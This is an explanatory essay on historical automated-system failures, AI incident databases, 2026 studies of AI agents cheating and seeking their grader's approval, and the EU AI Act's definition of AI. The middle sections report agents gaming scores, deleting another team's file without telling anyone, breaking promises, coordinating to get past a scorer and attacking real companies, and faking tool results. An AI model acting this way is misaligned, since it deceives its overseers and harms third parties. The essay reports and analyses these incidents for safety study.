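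As prices fell, many other automated traders stopped trading, as their owners had programmed them to do in unusual conditions. With so few buyers left, some shares in large companies sold for a penny. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) reports that nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared within minutes and that the market took more than half an hour to correct itself. The futures price began to recover after the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

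Most of the loss was temporary, but investors who sold when prices were lowest lost money. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had been made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and banned placeholder quotes, which were never meant to be used but had produced the absurd prices.

People still dispute how much the selling program contributed to the crash. The exchange where it ran argued that the program's orders were too small a part of the trading to have caused the fall. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Fortune's *Why we still can't prevent flash crashes* (2011) observed that the fast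 electronic markets "were not designed – they just happened". Each trading firm had tested its own programs, but nobody had tested them all together.

### Scoring people before computers

Officials used statistics to make decisions about people long before they had computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. He picked 21 facts about each man, including his offence, work record and "social type", such as "hobo" or "ne'er-do-well". Each man got one point for every fact that put him in a group that broke parole less often than average. In Burgess's table, 1.5% of men with 16 or more points had broken parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points.

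Burgess gave every fact the same weight, so his table was even simpler than a logistic regression. He also overstated its accuracy by testing it on the same men whose records he had used to build it. Illinois nevertheless employed sociologists in the 1930s to calculate such scores for its parole board. Today, commercial products such as COMPAS calculate similar scores.

Lenders took up the idea next. In 1941 the economist David Durand compared about 7,200 good and bad instalment loans to find out which facts about a borrower best distinguished the two. Fair Isaac, the company behind the American FICO score, sold its first scoring system in 1958. A clerk looked up the points for each answer on an application form, added them up and compared the total with a cut-off.

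A formula treats identical applications the same way, while a loan officer may not. But lenders learn only whether the people they accept repay, so their records don't show which applicants refused by earlier loan officers would have repaid. Noel Capon, a business professor, complained in 1982 that lenders would use any characteristic that predicted repayment, even if they couldn't explain why it did.

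A scoring program can preserve the prejudice of the people it replaces, as one did at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. The school used the program to screen applicants from 1982 to 1986. Geoffrey Franglen wrote it to reproduce the staff's past decisions, and it gave lower scores to women and to people with names that did not seem European. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. A spokesperson said that the program "merely replicated the discrimination" that the selectors already practised.

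### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made no predictions. Australians on unemployment and student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the government uses these reports to set each payment. From 2015, the welfare department compared the reports with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply old payslips, the program divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

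Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other half. The yearly income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates that the student was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit and owes A$2,600. But the student earned nothing in those fortnights, so no money is owed.

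Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually checked with employers first. The new scheme required recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Without the employer checks, the department could go from handling about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

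The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful, because the law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, later refunded the money, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

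### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials checked the riskiest applications but received no explanation of the scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

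A high score led only to a check. The ruinous debts came from how officials applied the law. A parent who received €10,000 but failed to pay €300 of their own share of the childcare bill could have to repay the whole €10,000. Officials also classed many parents as fraudsters and therefore refused them a repayment plan. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some lost their homes.

It is unclear how many of these families the model had selected. In one of the best-known cases, investigators stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. They did not need a score from the model to do this. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each affected parent at least €30,000. The tax authority also stopped using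 the model.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based a theory of safety on failures like these. In 1993 she and Clark Turner published an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Some of its software came from an older model, where the same kind of error had hurt no one because separate hardware blocked the beam. The manufacturer removed that hardware from the new machine and relied on the software, which made the error deadly.

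Leveson argued that people can die in an accident even when every part works as specified. Engineers had traditionally explained accidents as chains of events that began when a part broke. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Machines, operators, managers and regulators must each keep something within safe limits, and each needs accurate information about what they are controlling. An analyst looks for four kinds of mistake: a controller fails to act, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

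Applied to the 737 MAX, the method finds a lack of information at every level:

| Controller | What it had to control | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The angle of the nose | A second sensor reading |
| Pilots | The plane | Any description of MCAS |
| Boeing's engineers | The design | Realistic tests of how pilots would react |
| FAA | Boeing | A full picture of what MCAS could do |

More reliable software would not have helped, because the software did not fail. The same is true of Robodebt, whose program divided correctly by 26. Robodebt lacked someone with the authority to stop the scheme when recipients complained and lawyers raised doubts.

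Leveson's method has a weakness when people use it after an accident, since they can nearly always find some control that would have prevented it. The method also does not estimate how likely an accident is. It is more useful before a system goes into service, when engineers can still ask what would happen if a sensor were wrong.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that improving an AI system's model is not enough to make the system safe, because the hazards also depend on who uses it, whom it affects and which institutions oversee it. The Dutch scandal supports him. Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but officials could still have demanded €10,000 over a missing €300. Dobbe's approach requires someone to work out in advance what a system might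 do, which is easier for a function that moves one part of a plane than for a program with many uses.

### Counting old accidents as AI

Several of these failures now appear in lists of AI accidents. The best known list is the AI Incident Database, a public archive that held more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part, so that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The guide defines AI as machine capabilities "commonly associated with human intelligence", such as prediction, classification and perception. Under its rules, an AI system may also include rules,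 mechanical parts and human operators.

This definition does not depend on what anyone called the machine at the time, so editors can apply it to old events. The AI Incident Database lists the 2010 market crash as *Incident 28* and has another entry for Robodebt. It also lists MCAS as an AI system, although its annotators noted that they could not tell whether MCAS used machine learning or "sophisticated rules".

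The AI Incident Database's *Incident 27* dates from September 1983. A Soviet satellite warning system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches and reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he knew the system was new, he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and radar showed nothing. The entry lists the Soviet Union as the developer of an AI system and "All Life on Earth" as the harmed party.

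Whether the event meets the current rules is debatable. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented it, and a safeguard that works as intended does not qualify. Petrov was outside the system if it consisted only of the satellite and its computer. But the guide allows a system to include its human operators, and Petrov's job was to check the alarm, so he may count as a safeguard that worked as intended.

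The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses the term AI more broadly. Software writes the monitor's summaries and explanations, which the OECD does not present as its official view. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) classifies MCAS as AI because it "makes automated decisions based on sensor data to control the aircraft". By that reasoning, a thermostat is also AI. OECD's *AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street* (2023) applies the label to the trading programs of the 1987 stock market crash.

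Labelling old events in this way makes it hard to read a graph of AI incidents over time. Even the dates are uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* covers the St George's admissions program, which was in use from 1982 to 1986, but gives the incident date as March 1998. This looks like a misprint for March 1988, when the *British Medical Journal* discussed the case. One group of annotators dates it to 1979. In 2022 the editors also tightened the definition of an incident and removed several entries from the list, including one about a neural network that wrote bad Christmas carols.

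A larger problem is that many old events are never submitted. The database's founders found many of their cases through Google searches, which favour recent events and events that somebody has described as AI. Suppose automated systems caused 100 serious accidents in 1985 and 100 in 2025, and journalists connected two of the 1985 accidents and 80 of the 2025 accidents with AI. A count based on their articles would show a fortyfold increase, although the number of accidents had not changed. Adding a few famous cases from the 1980s hardly corrects this, because thousands of forgotten failures in factories, banks and aircraft remain uncounted.

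Some of the recent increase is real. Researchers at MIT who track the database report that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. Hardly anyone could have used such a system to clone a relative's voice in 1985, so a change in what journalists call AI does not explain all of the increase. Atherton and McGregor warn against using the counts as safety rates without knowing how widely people used the systems, and add that a lack of records does not show a lack of incidents.

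The individual inquiries are better evidence than the totals, and they suggest that a simple or fixed program can do a lot of damage. MCAS followed a rule that can be stated in two sentences, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Robodebt needed only division. Both could act on a large scale or with great force before anyone checked whether their inputs were accurate. Investigators studied these cases because they had gone badly, so the cases cannot show how often simple systems cause harm, or whether a system that learns would have caused more.

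## Do today's AI systems fail in the same ways as older ones?

Many failures of today's AI systems have clear precedents. By the early 1980s, a program was exploiting the way its designer scored it, and people have trusted unreliable machines for much longer. Some incidents in 2026 are harder to match to older failures. AI agents reasoned about how a test would score them, worked together in the hundreds, and attacked real companies while describing them as simulations. Researchers disagree about whether these failures are new or old ones in more capable systems.

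### The purpose put into the machine

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective while missing what the designers wanted. Norbert Wiener warned of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* published in May 1960. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

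Wiener was thinking of machines that learn. A checkers program of the time could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener took this as evidence against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, he wrote, its users need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

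Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, similarly observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a hospital judged on its surgical death rate can improve the figure by turning away the sickest patients.

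A more thorough search for a high score is more likely to exploit a flaw in the scoring rule. Suppose one in every thousand possible solutions to a task exploits a loophole and scores higher than any legitimate solution. A program that tries ten solutions at random has a 1% chance of finding the loophole, so the flaw will probably go unnoticed. Under the same rule, a program that tries a thousand has a 63% chance, and one that tries ten thousand is almost certain to find it.

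### Early cases

Around 1980 Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote EURISKO, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one on how useful it had been. Lenat reported in 1983 that one rule had quickly reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. EURISKO's rules could change its code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not alter it.

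In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Suppose the reward is one point per metre gained, and each lap takes the cyclist 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away. It earns 40 points a lap for as long as it keeps circling, so after 26 laps it has more than the 1,000 points it would get for riding 1,000 metres straight to the goal. Subtracting a point for every metre lost would reduce the reward for a lap to zero.

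Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of similar stories in 2018, from researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly keeping the best performers and varying them. In one case, researchers were trying to repair a program that sorted lists. The test checked only whether the items in the output were in order, so the evolved program returned an empty list. In another, programs competed at a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One won by playing moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory representing the board and crashed.

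Researchers passed these stories on because they were surprising, so the stories cannot show how often such failures happened. They do show that a program can thwart its designers without understanding them. The cyclist's only information about what Randløv and Alstrøm wanted was the reward they gave it.

### Cheating in 2026

Today's agents receive instructions in ordinary language, but they still take shortcuts that those instructions rule out. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

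Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the gap between two models from one company was almost as wide as the gap across the whole field. Training a large language model by reinforcement therefore does not inevitably lead to cheating. Some of the most capable models also cheated least, which counts against a simple reading of the loophole example, in which the strongest systems would cheat most.

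Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. In some of the other passes, they had looked up published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

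Such figures depend heavily on how people look for cheating. Kouremetis cites an earlier finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that only 0.3% of records from a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks showed cheating. NIST warned that its detection tool could miss cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes its counts as lower bounds, because the language model it uses as a monitor may miss some cheating.

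In some of these cases, the instructions were clear. The Decoder reports that in the British tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in its written reasoning and then carried them out. The simulated cyclist's designers could have told it to stop circling only by changing its reward. A language model, by contrast, is specified both by the instructions it receives and by whatever its developers rewarded in training, and these can conflict. Wiener's advice applies to both, but users can write only the instructions.

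### Models that please their grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles were trivial, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

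gap = (share using single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share using single quotes when users prefer them)

If the shares were 90% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero would mean the model favoured neither side, and a negative gap would mean it favoured users. To average across tests, the researchers used a version of this gap based on odds.

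The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party. However, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, but the method may also exaggerate the grader's influence. This problem matters less when comparing stages of one training run, because any constant bias would affect every stage equally.

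They compared four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

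Another experiment used honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
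|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of o3 broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after seeing documents that described a grader that rewards finishing. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it mostly honest, but documents describing leaders who wanted honesty made little difference. These results don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise, because the versions tested were unfinished and the documents described situations much like the test.

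Learning to cheat in one way also seems to affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, trained in reward hacking. When it chose between two equally good ways of writing code, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

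This makes a low score on a cheating test harder to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the case for worrying about small cheats. But a model that follows its grader might avoid cheating in a test because cheating would lower its grade. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason. A rate of 0.8% is much better than 62.8%, but on its own it does not show how the same model would behave without a grader.

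### Changed conditions and misplaced trust

Systems have also long failed when conditions changed. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues described a neural network they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with far more pneumonia than the other. It scored an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third. The network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, and that information alone was enough for an AUC of 0.86 on the first two systems' X-rays, but it was useless at the third.

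In its September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic describes an agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that accidentally made the target of its exercise unreachable. The agent tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a mistake in the test software. It then broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation. Like the X-ray network, the agent was operating in conditions its developers had not prepared for, but it could keep trying other actions, whereas the network could only give a wrong answer.

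People's excessive trust in machines has changed less. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The equipment switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The officers kept trusting it for more than a day, until the ship ran aground about 17 miles off course.

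The investigators of the largest agent incident of 2026 also relied on a machine, though they were open about it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and it produced well over a thousand pages. They found errors they had missed for some time, expected that others remained, and said they often had to defer to the model's judgement. The ship's officers could have checked their position against a second navigation system on the bridge, but Wijk and colleagues had no comparable check, because reading everything themselves would have taken far longer than the six days they spent at OpenAI.

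### What has no clear precedent

The incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity exercises, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

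Most of the attacking agents seem to have been looking for information about how the exercise would be scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer reached in a forbidden way. No such check existed, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had. The simulated cyclist circled because circling brought rewards, whereas the agents spent days trying to get past a check that they had wrongly inferred from a research paper about the exercise.

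Lehman's collection does contain a precedent for systems behaving differently under test. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to remove digital organisms whose mutations made them reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved not to reproduce when they received that environment's particular inputs, and so survived. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced their pollution only during them. But Volkswagen's software followed instructions that people had written, and Ofria's organisms needed many generations of selection by one particular test, whereas a language model can reason about a test it has never encountered.

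The agents' coordination is even harder to match in older systems. The trading programs in the 2010 market crash affected one another only through prices, but the OpenAI agents divided up work, appointed coordinators, and vetoed one another's plans. Some ran experiments because the results might help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chance of completing the exercise. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

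Anthropic's incidents involved single agents that misjudged their surroundings. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Yet when Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its reasoning steps.

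In November 1979, officers briefly mistook a training scenario on the live screens of the American missile warning system for a Soviet attack. The computers only displayed the scenario, and people had to decide whether it was real. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, wrongly judged for itself whether a situation was real and acted on that judgement.

### The old failure in more capable systems

There is a good case that none of this is fundamentally new. Anthropic concludes that its four incidents are more severe than any it had reported before but do not represent "a new kind of misalignment". In each one, a single model pursued its assigned task, and the company found no attempt to evade oversight. That conclusion does not cover a separate British test in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed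 signs of deception during safety tests*.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes the OpenAI break-in as mainly a failure of containment and argues that security principles three decades old still determine the outcome. He is right that proper isolation would have prevented the attacks, just as Lenat's protected code stopped EURISKO's rules from rewriting the way they were scored. But isolation can block an attack whatever the reason for it, so its success would not show why the agents behaved as they did.

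Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that a simpler explanation was that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. On this view, the agents behaved as EURISKO's rule did but had far more methods available.

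Records of other incidents give this view some support. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. None of the agents on the list effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The Hugging Face agents went somewhat further, and about 7% of the records contained faked tool results, although the ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious trials. When the agents reasoned about faking records, they aimed to fool the automatic scorer and almost never to fool people.

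### How to tell the two readings apart

If these incidents are ordinary specification gaming, the behaviour should disappear when the task is possible and the scoring is sound, and it should not appear where it cannot improve the score. If training has produced a broader tendency, such as seeking any grader's approval or siding with other agents, the behaviour should also appear in situations where it does not help with the task.

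The o3 experiments suggest that the model learned a broader tendency rather than a few tricks that scored well. If it had learned only tricks, it should have kept using them whatever the documents said about the grader, but the late version's honesty changed with those documents. This is still a version of the old problem, since the model learned to pursue a proxy for what its developers wanted. But the proxy is now the grading process itself, which developers cannot remove by closing one loophole.

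The Hugging Face evidence is more ambiguous. Agents that sacrificed their own chances to help others were not simply maximising their own scores. But many of them had already concluded that their tasks were hopeless, and a researcher told the investigators that some training had rewarded agents for collaborating. The agents may therefore have learned to help the group in training and kept doing so where it was inappropriate, which would make this a failure under changed conditions.

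Anthropic's experiments tested whether Claude Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. If it had, stronger evidence that its targets were real should have stopped it. Such evidence made the model more likely to write that the internet might be real, but did not clearly change its actions. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. The model also seemed to persist with whatever it had started. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next step, but 40% when placed three steps earlier.

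Simulated tests cannot easily settle the question. In a simulation of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted this way only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They may have been showing good judgement about their surroundings, or they may have been making an excuse that they would also use in a real system.

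Tracing the behaviour to its origin would help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. Anthropic looked for the source of Claude Mythos 5's biased reading of the evidence and found no single cause.

The most direct test of the old explanation would be to run the Hugging Face agents again in secure isolation, with solvable exercises, a scorer whose workings they could see, and the same opportunity to exchange messages. The explanation would be enough if the agents solved the exercises and ignored one another, but not if they still organised themselves to get around the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI gave them no access to it and said that its own researchers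 had none either.

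## How do laws decide whether an old statistical model counts as AI?

Legislators and regulators disagree about whether an old statistical model counts as AI because some look at how people built a program, some at what it decides, and some at how much computing its developers used. A logistic regression, for example, counts as AI when an American federal agency uses it but as an ordinary "model" when an American bank does, and it may not count as AI in the European Union.

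Suppose a programmer fits a logistic regression to the records of 20,000 past borrowers, using twenty facts about each, such as income and missed payments. The model then estimates each new applicant's probability of defaulting. Joseph Berkson already knew the formula in 1944. A bank in Dublin, a federal agency that lends to farmers and a bank in Ohio would each face different rules if they used this model.

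### The European Union begins with a list

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal counted software as AI if it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions and was developed with a technique listed in an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic-based approaches such as expert systems, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The loan model qualified as both machine learning and statistics. Read literally, the annex also covered the landlord's straight line fitted to two hundred rents.

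This wide definition would have placed little burden on most people, because the proposal kept its strict duties for "high-risk" uses. None of those duties would have applied to the landlord's line. But the high-risk uses included deciding who gets credit, so lenders could avoid the duties only if their models did not count as AI.

In December 2022 the member states agreed on a version without the statistical entry, and the legislators later dropped the annex. The final Act, in force since August 2024, takes most of its definition from the OECD. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings.

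Most of this definition excludes very little. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly. Adaptation is optional, because the Act's definition uses the word "may". The remaining requirement is inference, which the Commission takes to include deriving a model from data while the system is being built. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on emails that people have labeled as spam or not spam. The loan model learned in the same way from borrowers labeled as having defaulted or not, so it is an AI system by this part of the guidelines.

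### Too simple or too familiar

The guidelines then describe systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission says these systems do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that a possible sign of this is that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years".

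The paragraph may mean that regression is a traditional method, so the loan model is not AI. Or it may exempt only software that helps another program calculate faster, and mention regression as a calculation such software might speed up. The next paragraph supports this second, narrower reading, since its example is a machine learning component that approximates the behaviour of clouds inside a weather simulation.

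The paragraph also mixes up a model with the method of fitting it. Logistic regression is a model, and programmers find its weights by optimisation, as they do for a neural network.

Long use is an odd reason to exempt a system. Banks have used neural networks to read cheques since the 1990s, and modems have contained adaptive filters since the 1960s. The Commission does not say how many years are enough, so the same reasoning could one day exempt language models simply because they had been in use for a long time. However, the Commission calls long use only an indication, so a system that has been used for decades may still not be exempt.

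Paragraph 49 excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. The Commission's examples are very simple, such as predicting that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. The loan model does better than an average, so this paragraph probably doesn't exclude it. Taken literally, though, the test depends on how well a system performs, not how it works. Dressel and Farid nearly matched COMPAS with a two-input formula. If their formula is a basic statistical learning rule, the Act would not cover a large neural network that predicted no better than the formula.

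A chess program that uses minimax is also excluded. It looks several moves ahead, assumes that each player will choose the best available move, and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis are included because they draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms using knowledge that doctors supplied. Yet both kinds of program apply rules people wrote, neither learns from data, and researchers in the 1970s would have called both AI. A later paragraph even refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the ones that are included.

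Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in the guidelines' examples. The history of the text partly explains this.

### The banks' campaign

In January 2024, financial trade associations said in the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) that most credit scores come from traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees, and asked legislators not to disrupt these techniques. That December, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* that the European Commission had told national representatives it regarded them as AI.

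Two months later, a dispute between the Commission's own departments over logistic regression delayed the guidelines, according to *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission published a first version the next day. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) summarised it as excluding logistic regression, as the banks had asked. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower definition.

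These lenders wanted regulators to accept that they did not use AI, whereas firms that engage in AI washing want investors to believe that they do. The lenders had a reasonable case, because banks already answer to supervisors for their models and a second set of rules costs money. Leaseurope adds that genuine AI shows autonomy, adaptiveness and inferential reasoning, while logistic regression is deterministic, interpretable and fixed after deployment. Those features do not separate the two very well. Article 3(1) makes adaptation optional, and developers commonly keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it. Interpretability is a real difference, but the definition does not mention it.

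An interpretable model can still treat people unequally. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The logistic regression did not use sensitive characteristics as inputs, but a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group still received favourable results only 0.67 times as often as other applicants. If the lender approved 60% of the others, for example, it would approve about 40% of that group. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792 compared with 0.734 for the logistic regression, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and slightly reduced accuracy. One lender's records cannot show how common such gaps are, but they suggest that a regulator worried about discrimination should examine both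 models, and the neural network more closely.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, denied that the banks had won. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 mentions regression only in connection with optimisation. The guidelines distinguish systems that adjust themselves to compute faster from systems that adjust their "decision making models". In ICCL's view, a regression used to decide who receives a public benefit belongs to the second group, so the Act still covers it.

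ICCL also found a contradiction between the guidelines and the Act. Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, says that the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", but paragraph 42 of the guidelines describes systems that can infer yet do not go beyond basic data processing. ICCL was replying to the February version, and the Commission kept the disputed passages when it formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025.

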